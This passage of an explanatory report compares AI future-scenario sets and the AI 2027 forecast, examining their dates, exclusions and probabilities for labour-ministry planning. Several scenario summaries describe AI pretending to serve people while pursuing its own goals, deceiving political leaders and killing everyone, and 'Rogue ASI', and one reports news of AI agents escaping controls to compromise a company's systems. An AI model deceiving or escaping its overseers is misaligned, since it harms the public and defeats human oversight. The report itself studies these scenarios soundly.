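The alignment exclusion fixes two answers, so it removes a quarter of the list. The US-China race exclusion also fixes two, but it removes only 64 combinations because the alignment exclusion has already removed the other 64 that match it. The front-runner exclusion fixes three answers and removes an eighth of what is left, and the open-weight exclusion then removes a quarter of the remainder. The order of the exclusions affects how many combinations each one appears to remove, but not the final total of 210.

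CFG excludes futures with neither automated research nor scalable alignment because it judges that misalignment matters less when AI is less capable. Neither existed in April 2025, when CFG finished its work. Taken literally, the exclusion rules out futures where that remains true, and allows slow progress only where developers have solved alignment. It makes more sense if CFG was merging slow progress with and without scalable alignment into one case because it saw no reason to distinguish them.

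CFG predicts that governments would probably not make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains that automated research would bring. But they might start an AI race because they expect such gains, or because they want better drones and cyberweapons. The UK team kept a scenario close to a race without rapid gains. This scenario, Open Frontier, has the lowest capability score and a low score for global cooperation.

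CFG excludes scenarios that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow US lead. This is mostly a matter of logic, since an American company can't be both more than a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. CFG makes an exception for a treaty, under which an international consortium could be the front-runner. When explaining the exclusion, CFG describes the US lead as at least a year, but its table defines the lead as less than a year, and only the table's definition produces a contradiction. Taken literally, that definition also rules out a Chinese developer with a one-year lead and no treaty, because an American company that is behind China is also less than a year ahead of it.

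CFG removed scenarios in which open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It says it did this to keep the set manageable and because it thought cases of misuse were more useful to policymakers, not because the removed scenarios were unlikely. Someone who expects powerful open models to do little harm will therefore find that future missing from the set, though CFG doesn't argue that it is wrong. The notation is again mistaken here, since it excludes open-weight models where safeguards have failed, which is the case CFG wanted to keep. The total is 210 either way.

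Together, these judgements shift the list towards one side of the timelines dispute, the view that AI will soon automate research. AI research is automated in half of the original 512 combinations but in 168 of the remaining 210, or 80%, because the exclusions concerning alignment and the race remove only futures without this automation. The 80% is not a probability, since the combinations are not equally likely.

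The futures left after the exclusions still include some strange ones. In 84 of the 210, AI can triple the speed of AI research but can't reliably do a six-step office task.

Most of the selection came after the four exclusions, which cut the list by a factor of about 2.4, to 210 combinations. CFG then reduced these to ten storylines, a further factor of 21, by grouping similar futures and asking whether a change in one parameter would matter to a decision-maker. Twenty outside experts, none with direct ties to the AI industry, then commented on the drafts. For example, CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some of the feedback suggested a long standoff instead, so CFG wrote both endings.

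CFG's published set, *The future of AI*, has five core scenarios, each with two endings. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate with useful but imperfect agents. In Diplomacy and Arms Race, AI speeds up its own development, and governments cooperate in the first and compete in the second. In Take-off, AI agents triple the speed of research at two companies during 2027. Before the year ends, one of them claims to have reached AGI, although experts disagree. By the summer of 2028, both have almost fully automated their research. By 2032, AI has either brought abundance or been pretending to serve people while pursuing its own goals.

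None of the nine parameters contains a date. CFG added dates later, when it wrote the stories year by year. Morphological analysis can show that automated research is compatible with a treaty or with a narrow US lead, but it can't show that any of this will happen in 2027. That date depends on the same kinds of evidence and judgement as any other AI timeline.

### The OECD's single axis

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) took a simpler approach in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries). They varied only the rate of AI progress, which by 2030 has stalled, slowed, continued or accelerated in their four scenarios. They reviewed research, interviewed nine technical experts and asked a larger group to review the scenarios. They give arguments for and against the plausibility of each scenario, along with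 a historical parallel. For a stall, the parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.

The team supplemented the scenarios by extrapolating trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete at least half the time. For software, this length had been doubling about every seven months. The stall scenario assumes a plateau at twice the 2025 level, so by mid-2030 AI can complete software tasks of 4 hours. In the slower scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer, and the length reaches 2 days by then. In the next, the pace is unchanged and the length reaches 24 days. In the fastest, each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, and the length exceeds a month.

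A rough calculation shows how much depends on the doubling time. The team stopped collecting evidence in October 2025, 56 months before mid-2030. A steady doubling time of seven months allows eight doublings in that period, a 256-fold increase. If each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, the same period allows between four and five, or roughly a 25-fold increase. That is the difference between a project lasting weeks and a two-day task, yet most people would struggle to tell which pattern a year or two of new data supported. The level at which progress might stall is just as hard to judge, and METR's measurements had already passed the four-hour ceiling by February 2026.

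In the fastest scenario, AI matches people at most or all cognitive abilities by 2030 and can do almost any professional task on a computer. Hobbs and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a "speculative" variant in which AI also equals people at physical work, though many would apply it to the main version too. They score AI on nine abilities, with 5 as roughly human level. The main version scores 4 on physical manipulation and robotic intelligence and 5 on everything else, while the AGI variant scores 5 throughout. AGI therefore looks more remote in the OECD paper than in a study that counts only cognitive work, even though the two may describe the same AI. Another variant reaches superintelligence.

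The interviewed experts mostly expected AI performance in line with slowing or continued progress, but all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought the fastest scenario or superintelligence plausible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. The team concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of its scenarios.

A single axis is easy to understand and addresses the timelines dispute directly. But it shares the weakness of Shell's "first-generation" scenarios, because officials who read that progress may stall, slow, continue or accelerate learn little about how a labour market would respond. The variants are more helpful. In "Digital-Only AI", for example, AI does a month's professional work on a computer but remains poor at physical tasks, so a ministry has reason to train electricians even if it expects rapid progress.

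### Planning for superintelligence first

In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office brought about 30 people to Ottawa to discuss AI and national security. The participants included intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine five rates of progress, two answers to whether people can control advanced AI, and three answers to how many developers are at the frontier. They chose five of the 30 possible combinations as scenarios.

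Cass-Beggs and da Mota define superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds people at most or all cognitive abilities. It exists by 2030 in six of the 30 combinations but in three of the five scenarios they chose. Two or more powers control superintelligent systems in "Hypercompetition", only one does in "Hyperpower", and nobody can control them in "Rogue ASI". The other two scenarios are a stall and "Precarious Precipice", in which AI is advanced but has not reached AGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately favoured extreme futures because these are harder to manage and governments usually neglect them.

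They consider three of their five scenarios unlikely. They call a stall highly unrealistic given recent trends, but include it to mark the lower limit and to isolate the effects of wider adoption. They also doubt that people could control a superintelligence, at least if it arrived soon, but they include two scenarios in which people do, because some companies and policymakers are counting on being able to.

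The set has no scenario in which AI reaches human level and stays there for a while. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect the AGI stage to be brief, since developers could immediately run many copies at high speed and reach superintelligence soon afterwards. The set therefore excludes the slower takeoff that some researchers expect because of bottlenecks.

The reason for starting with the extremes is that the stakes are so high. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that it would be irresponsible for governments to have no plan even if AGI or superintelligence had only a 5% chance of arriving within five years. This is a good argument for preparations that are small compared with the harm they might prevent, such as an emergency plan for income support, but a much weaker one for steps that would be serious mistakes in the other 95% of cases, such as closing the ministry's accountancy colleges.

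### Where the sets put imminent arrival

The table uses each organisation's own description of its fastest scenarios, since the definitions differ.

| Set | Near-term AGI or beyond | By when | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, June 2026 | Take-Off: outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | From 2029 | Stress test for policies |
| CFG, 2025 | Take-off: a disputed claim of AGI, then almost fully automated AI research | End of 2027, then summer 2028 | One branch among equals |
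| Hobbs and colleagues for the OECD, February 2026 | Progress Accelerates: human level at most or all cognitive abilities | 2030 | One branch among equals, with superintelligence as a speculative variant |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota for CIGI, 2026 | Three scenarios with superintelligence | 2030 | Priority contingency |

All four organisations consider transformative AI by about 2030 plausible enough to include in their scenarios, though the first three decline to say how likely it is. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be, because the people who write AI scenarios read and advise each other. CFG's list of expert advisers includes Cass-Beggs and da Mota, as well as Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project, and CFG credits Hobbs and Docherty with individual contributions.

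The format also affects when AGI arrives in these scenarios. Three of the sets describe the world in 2030, so any AGI in them has to arrive by then. Someone who expects AGI in 2034 could therefore choose the same slow scenario as someone who never expects it. The OECD team acknowledges that some of its experts expected slow progress to 2030 but very capable AI in later decades. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say that planners could use 2027 or 2035 instead, which would change how likely each level of capability was. The labour ministry's programme runs until the end of 2036, so the ministry would need to extend all of these sets. It could start from the UK team's short outlook to 2040 for each scenario. In the Slow Burn outlook, a long period of slow progress could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough.

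### Scenarios for business and the economy

*Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026) offers business leaders a similar set of four trajectories to use in planning. Snyder, a senior fellow at the Wharton School, published them on 24 November 2026. He starts from six months of news that pointed in different directions, including news that AI agents had escaped their controls and compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

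The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), which draws on the views of companies' chief strategy officers, is closer to the ministry's concerns. According to Zee News' *AI could reshape jobs globally by 2030, asserts WEF white paper*, the scenarios depend on how far AI advances and how ready the workforce is. Rapid advances lead to either "Supercharged Progress", which brings new occupations, or "The Age of Displacement", in which automation outpaces retraining. Slower advances lead to either a "Co-Pilot Economy", in which AI mainly assists workers, or "Stalled Progress".

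The World Economic Forum's "Stalled Progress" scenario has almost the same name as the OECD's stall, which describes a limit on the technology. In the Forum's scenario, AI keeps improving steadily, but productivity is patchy because workers lack the skills to use it. An official who compared the two sets by their titles would miss this difference.

Two factors with two values each give only four combinations, so the Forum could keep them all. But using only two factors leaves out a lot, such as who controls AI and whether it is safe.

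Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built the scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* with an economic model instead of a workshop. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In the model, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity and forces displaced workers to look for work in other occupations. The team ran the model for modest, substantial and extreme change. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

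These figures would help the ministry estimate how many retraining places it might need. They also make the assumption about diffusion explicit. In the extreme case, AI spreads much faster than Scott Alexander expects. The model can calculate the consequences of either pace, but its user has to choose which one to assume.

### What the UK scenarios leave out

The Government Office for Science left new UK government policies out of its scenarios so that officials could use them to test their own proposals. If a scenario already included a successful national retraining scheme, officials couldn't use it to find out whether the country needed one. The scenarios therefore serve as a baseline that a new policy would have to improve on.

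This also explains why the 2023 set was so bleak. Most of the experts the office consulted thought that governments would have to act to control the risks and secure the benefits of AI. Because the scenarios left out British policy, the team deliberately avoided any that were largely favourable. It acknowledged that a better future was possible and that it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so the absence of policy was a test condition rather than a prediction.

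Leaving out policy is easier to justify for Britain than for the United States or China, because a medium-sized country has limited influence over how fast AI advances, and the scenarios do include what other governments do. But Britain has far more influence over how its own employers use AI. If half of a country's accountants lost their jobs within two years, its government would probably step in, and adoption might slow. The Government Office for Science recognises that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if it led to major government intervention, but its scenarios exclude such intervention.

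CFG made the opposite choice. Its Diplomacy scenario depends on what governments do after a dangerous AI incident, and its two endings differ in whether their cooperation succeeds. The scenario shows officials which decisions might matter, but they can't easily use it to test a treaty, since its story already contains one. The labour ministry has the same difficulty with the World Economic Forum's scenarios, because workforce readiness, which its programme is meant to improve, is one of the two factors that define them.

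The UK team also generally assumes that more capable AI will be adopted more widely, because it will be more reliable and so have more uses and earn more trust. The team lists this assumption as a limitation, since restricted access, legal barriers or organisational habits could keep adoption low even if AI were very capable, and fewer people would then lose their jobs. Economic skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor think this could happen, so the assumption favours their opponents in the dispute about diffusion.

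The 2023 set left more room for capable AI that is little used, since its "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scenario scored 5 for capability but only 2 for use. In the 2026 set, Augmented Growth comes nearest, because social, legal and practical obstacles keep people involved in most tasks, but adoption is still fairly high and the economy booms. CFG excludes the question at an earlier stage by treating rapid uptake and job losses as downstream effects. Some of its endings do have powerful AI that few people can use, but only because governments restrict it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list the rate of adoption among many other variables that readers may want to explore. Hobbs and colleagues mention that slow adoption could accompany rapid progress, but they don't develop the idea.

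The labour ministry would therefore have to write this scenario itself. AI could do an accountant's whole job by 2029, but liability rules, old software and cautious clients might keep most accountants employed until after the programme closes in 2036. The three-year accountancy course, which may be worthless in Take-Off, would still lead to jobs for most graduates.

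## Is a single detailed story such as AI 2027 a forecast or a scenario?

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, one long story rather than a set of scenarios. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to the arrival of superintelligence at the end of 2027. They call the story a scenario, but they also describe it as their best guess and say they aim for predictive accuracy. The teams behind the scenario sets had other aims. The UK team picked its futures for diversity, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota included some they considered unlikely.

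AI 2027 began with a 2021 blog post in which Daniel Kokotajlo described the years up to 2026. He got many things wrong, but more than a year before ChatGPT he predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, explains that the promised sequel about 2027 did not appear while Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to produce it.

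The team wrote AI 2027 in order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing one period at a time until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which the players act out a crisis) and comments from more than 100 people. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team had not aimed for any particular ending. The first one turned out badly for humanity, so they wrote a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises. Neither ending is a recommendation, unlike the team's later AI 2040.

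### From coding agents to superintelligence

In the story, AI agents in mid-2025 can order a meal or edit a spreadsheet but often bungle the job, while more specialised agents begin to change programming and research. OpenBrain then builds the world's largest data centres and trains Agent-1 with about 200 times the computing power used for GPT-4. The company concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, to stay ahead of its American rivals and a Chinese company called DeepCent.

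In AI 2027, each model helps to build the next one. AI fully automates coding in early 2027, then the rest of AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. OpenBrain's staff train their models to be honest and obedient, but they can't tell whether a model has adopted those aims or only learned to pass its tests. In the "race" ending, the resulting AI deceives political leaders and eventually kills everyone. The outcome is better in the "slowdown" ending.

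AI 2027's argument has three main steps: coding agents become good enough to automate AI research, automated research produces superintelligence within months, and competition discourages the leading company from stopping to check its work. A reader can accept one step and reject the next. LeCun would reject the first. Economists who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy could accept the first two, since both happen inside one company.

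### The calculation behind the date

A separate timelines model supports the choice of 2027. It estimates when a "superhuman coder" will exist, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply (titotal, 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*). The computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code line by line.

The simpler of the two methods in AI 2027's timelines forecast starts from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success. The forecasters set this length at 15 minutes in 2025, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Each then chose the length that would indicate a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland chose 10 years of human work, to allow for the limitations of METR's tests, and a colleague chose 1.5 months of work. They gave a probability of about 40% to the doubling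 time staying constant, and about the same to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The table shows how long each combination takes, assuming 167 working hours in a month.

| Task length required | Steady doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

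The two forecasters require task lengths that differ by a factor of 80. This difference moves the predicted date by 28 months on the steady curve, but by less than eight months on the curve where each doubling takes a tenth less time than the last. The doubling times on that second curve add up to a finite total, because 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 and so on comes to 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The curve therefore reaches infinity after 45 months, regardless of where it started or how long a task the forecaster requires.

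The model then shortens these times, because AI would increasingly speed up the research, and adds a few months for the superhuman coder to become cheap. The forecasters ran the model many times, drawing inputs from ranges around their best guesses, to get a distribution of dates.

The forecasters preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps". They estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, the set of research-engineering tasks described earlier, and how much longer it would take to handle month-long software projects. They then added their guesses of the time needed to close several remaining gaps, such as working with much larger bodies of code.

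### titotal's objections and the team's reply

Most of titotal's objections concern the model's structure. When a Reddit user cut the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. Because the forecast barely depends on how capable AI is today, measurements of today's AI can't support it much.

The model also fitted past data poorly. When run backwards, it implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by far more than the 3–30% that one of the forecasters had estimated. titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the past about equally well, and better than the team's curves, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a task length of a few months. In the second method, the team fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores and then used dates they had chosen themselves in the simulation.

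Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty, dropped one argument for the superexponential curve because it actually counted against the curve, and agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent the model. They still kept the curve. Lifland thought moving from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks would probably be much easier than moving from one-day to ten-day tasks. titotal answered that, at the extreme, the curve has AI going from 1,000-year to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, before counting any help from AI, and asked what could cause such a jump.

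Lifland's wider defence was that nobody has data on every relevant factor, and that this was still the "least bad" model available. He had tried not to adjust the inputs to suit his existing beliefs but thought he probably had done so to some extent, and he accepted that "the level of free parameters is a reason to distrust our forecasts". *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* supports him on one point, arguing that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

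The critique seriously weakens the model as a source of dates, but it does much less to weaken the claim that 2027 was possible. An updated version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030, but the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was still 25–40%, and Lifland put it above 10% even without the disputed curve. titotal drew six curves to show how many stories fit the data, and they put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never.

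In August 2026 the team conceded much of the argument. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists two "huge weaknesses" of forecasts based on task length: nobody knows what length corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite length does, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. Because of these weaknesses, the team added the methods based on coding uplift and revenue.

A commenter on titotal's post suggested that the team already held its views and used the model to check that those views did not contradict known trends. That is a legitimate use of a model, but people who saw the graphs and simulations could easily have assumed that the date came from them.

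### What "2027" meant

When AI 2027 was published, 2027 was its authors' most likely single year, and their medians were somewhat later. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note to the website explaining this.

That same month Gary Marcus wrote, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, that even Kokotajlo now agreed that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. Kokotajlo's median in January was December 2030, which made that only as likely as not. Several newspapers then reported that he had delayed his forecast. The AI Futures Project objected that they had compared the old mode with the new median, which exaggerates any change. The newspapers had also presented the website's default output as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's inputs. The team acknowledged that it had not published its new mode or its old medians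 very prominently.

Toby Ord's essay for Forethought shows how a single year can hide a forecaster's uncertainty. Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution for when AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. It peaked in 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that AI would reach that level by then. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this would conclude that Kokotajlo had "no idea when it will happen". Ord thinks that summary understates the information in the distribution, but is better than "four years", which most people would hear as three to five.

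Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the third, and 24% after that. The third term ends in January 2037, within weeks of the end of the labour ministry's programme. On these figures, Kokotajlo gave a 76% chance that AI would match top experts before the programme ended, which is far easier for the ministry to use than "2027".

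### Delays in the physical world

Other critics doubt the speed of the story on practical grounds. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, quotes Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report. Murray argues that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to happen, and that the enormous inertia of the real world will delay any complete change in society.

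This objection is stronger against the later part of the story than the earlier part. Slow hospitals and tax offices would not delay a company that automates its own research. Their slowness matters a great deal later, when AI automates the whole economy in a year or two, because factories, permits and power lines would also have to keep up.

The AI 2027 team later gave more weight to the physical limits on research. By early 2026 it expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which pushed its forecast dates back. The critic titotal listed other influences missing from the model, including regulation, total investment and the supply of data. The team published a forecast adjusted for geopolitics and the economy but did not explain the adjustment.

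Writing a story period by period also tends to leave out delays. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 10% chance of a long delay. At each step, the most likely outcome is no long delay, so an author who always picks the most likely outcome will write a story without any. Yet if the steps are independent, the chance of at least one long delay is 65%.

### The pull of one vivid path

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, and Vice President Vance mentioned the story. Marcus calls it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He accepts that events could go exactly as described but thinks this is very unlikely. He also complains that such stories help AI companies raise money by making AGI seem imminent.

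Marcus is right about the exact path, but his point also applies to any other detailed story, including one in which AI stalls. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the authors thought the large elements of the story were the most likely ones, but not its details. He puts the chance of the AI having the particular goals described at perhaps 10–20%. If a story contained three independent details with a 15% chance each, the chance of all three would be about 0.3%. Yet experiments on vivid stories suggest that added detail can make an outcome seem more likely.

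The AI 2027 website warns readers that the story is one of many possible futures and compares the task to predicting the course of a third world war. The timelines model had no similarly prominent warning that it relied on judgement. Lifland considered adding one after titotal's critique but hesitated because he feared that readers from outside his community would then dismiss the forecast as useless. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning.

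When Kokotajlo and Lifland posted the first half of the story on the Effective Altruism Forum, they hoped it would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare". Scenarios often have this aim, which is much easier to meet than predictive accuracy.

### How the story compared with events

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and put overall progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

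| Measure | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The total depends on how the measures are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged by category to keep them from dominating the total. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The length of coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model but 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous graph, so someone who remembered only the graph would have thought progress was well behind schedule.

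The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. Progress was only 17% of what the story predicted on the measure closest to its central mechanism, how much AI speeds up AI research. The team pointed out in reply that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the story's prediction. The low figure for research also came largely from a lower estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025, which meant the team had started its story from too high an estimate.

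Most of the predictions that could not be measured scored well, but the authors graded their own predictions, and some of the wording was loose. For example, they had written that companies would update their models "frequently". One reader took this to mean every day or week and gave the authors a B.

In the story, takeoff runs from the beginning to the end of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At the graded pace, 65% of the story's, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

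### The revisions of 2026

The team's dates then moved earlier three times.

| Published | Main change |
|---|---|
| January | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder is late 2029 |
| April | The median moves to mid-2028 |
| August | It moves to November 2027, and the team now judges progress to be 70–90% as fast as in the story |
| November | All the authors expect AI to automate AI research during 2027 |

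In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030 and Brendan Halstead's was January 2029. They replaced those estimates less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If they are right, the ministry's first accountancy students could lose their job prospects within a year of enrolling.

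The main reason for the change was a METR study of Anthropic. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data, including test scores for three unreleased models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80% of the speedup came from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI progress was therefore about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of the original story. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November.

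The team extrapolated from the new figure in several ways, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of its own model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

METR based its estimate on tasks that are easy to measure, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. So outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the two questions that matter most to the forecast.

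Data from other companies suggest slower progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than it does in AI 2027. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had not released enough. Both findings may be correct, since AI could be improving quickly on tidy tasks and slowly on messy ones. The ministry would then need to know which kind of task accountancy more closely resembles.

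Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. That caution seems sensible, because the model gave the actual result less than a 4% chance, which is good evidence that the model was wrong, as the team accepts. The team had not settled on an explanation when it published its new dates.

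### What one path offers that a set does not

The story in AI 2027 is a scenario, while the probability distributions behind it are forecasts. People confuse the two when they treat the story's dates as if those probabilities applied to them.

The greatest advantage of a single detailed story over a set of scenarios is causal detail. CFG could leave 84 combinations on its list in which AI triples the speed of research but can't reliably do a six-step office task. An author describing a month in that world would soon have to explain how the research got done. Kahn and Wiener valued scenarios for the same reason.

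People can also measure how wrong a single path is. Hobbs and colleagues describe four rates of progress, so almost any result by 2030 will fall close to one of them. The AI 2027 team published one trajectory with numbers, and could then compare it with events and adjust its expectations. Some of those numbers depend on the model used. At the story's pace, AI at the end of 2026 should complete tasks about three working weeks long according to the team's original model, but about a year long according to a trajectory fitted in its newer model.

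Publishing so much detail also made the mistakes easy to find. titotal could test the model because the code was public, and the team offered prizes for the best alternative stories. The story gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but when the team graded the story, it found that the real lead at the end of 2025 was two months at most. A company with such a small lead has much less room to slow down, so anyone who finds the hopeful ending plausible now has to explain why its rivals would slow down too.

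## Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The AI 2027 team published probabilities alongside its story, but most teams that write sets of AI scenarios decline to. Hobbs and colleagues assign none to the OECD's four rates of progress because the future of AI is so uncertain, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict it. The Government Office for Science puts likelihood outside the scope of its 2026 scenarios, arguing that nobody can resolve deep uncertainty by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. It still finds that AI systems will "likely" work with more autonomy by 2030, and it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI.

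Some sets of scenarios cannot be given probabilities, because the probabilities add up to 100% only if the scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping. The OECD's four scenarios come close, because AI progress must roughly stall, slow, continue or accelerate. The UK's five scenarios overlap, since the Government Office for Science expects the real future to contain elements of each. A probability for a single detailed story is useful only if it refers to the broad class of futures the story represents, not to every detail.

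The first argument against giving scenarios probabilities is that there is no agreed model for calculating them. If two of the labour ministry's experts put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at 56% and 15%, the average would be about 36%, which neither expert believes but officials may treat as a measurement. Managers may also prepare only for the scenario that planners label the most likely, which would bring back the single forecast that scenarios were meant to replace.

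Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested the worry about false precision on 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. Rounding the forecasts to the few levels that phrases such as "likely" and "very unlikely" convey made them consistently less accurate, which means the finer distinctions contained real information. But the tournament's questions were mostly short-range and had clear answers, so this is weak support for giving a precise probability of AGI by 2036.

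The main argument for including probabilities is that readers will weigh the scenarios anyway. A reader who treats the five UK scenarios as equally likely gives Take-Off a 20% chance, but one who groups them by their three rates of technological progress may give it 33%. Equal weighting also gives the OECD's fastest scenario a 25% chance and superintelligence by 2030 a 60% chance in the Canadian set, although Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider three of their five scenarios unlikely. Nobody has argued for any of these figures, which come only from counting scenarios or groups of scenarios.

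### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists have argued about this for a quarter of a century. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100 in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The report called its six illustrative scenarios "equally sound". The scenario team argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the 40, according to *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004).

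The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers could not judge the danger of climate change without knowing how likely each level of warming was, and that if the experts did not estimate the odds, less qualified people would. That year, some climate modellers who needed a probability range for warming gave 35 of the scenarios equal weight, because the IPCC had offered no other weights.

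Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences are based on repeated observations, whereas future emissions depend on choices people have not yet made. They feared that expert probabilities would hide this uncertainty behind false authority. Their argument is a good reason not to treat such probabilities as measured frequencies, but a weaker reason to avoid them altogether, since people make useful forecasts of elections, which also happen once and depend on human choices.

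The best evidence for Schneider's side came from the next generation of climate scenarios. In 2011 researchers published four pathways for climate modellers, named after the extra heat that the atmosphere would trap by 2100. *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) traces how people came to misread the highest one. Its creators took it from around the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without climate policy and attached "no likelihood or preference" to it. But it was the only one of the four without climate policy, and the paper that introduced it described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". The paper's lead author, Keywan Riahi, meant the high end of the business-as-usual range. Hundreds of later papers simply called it business as usual, and Riahi told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer.

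Researchers who estimated the likelihood of RCP8.5 disagreed widely. Energy experts gave it a 5% chance among futures without climate policy, while a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus put the chance of exceeding it by 2100 at 35%. Under both estimates, RCP8.5 was far from the expected outcome.

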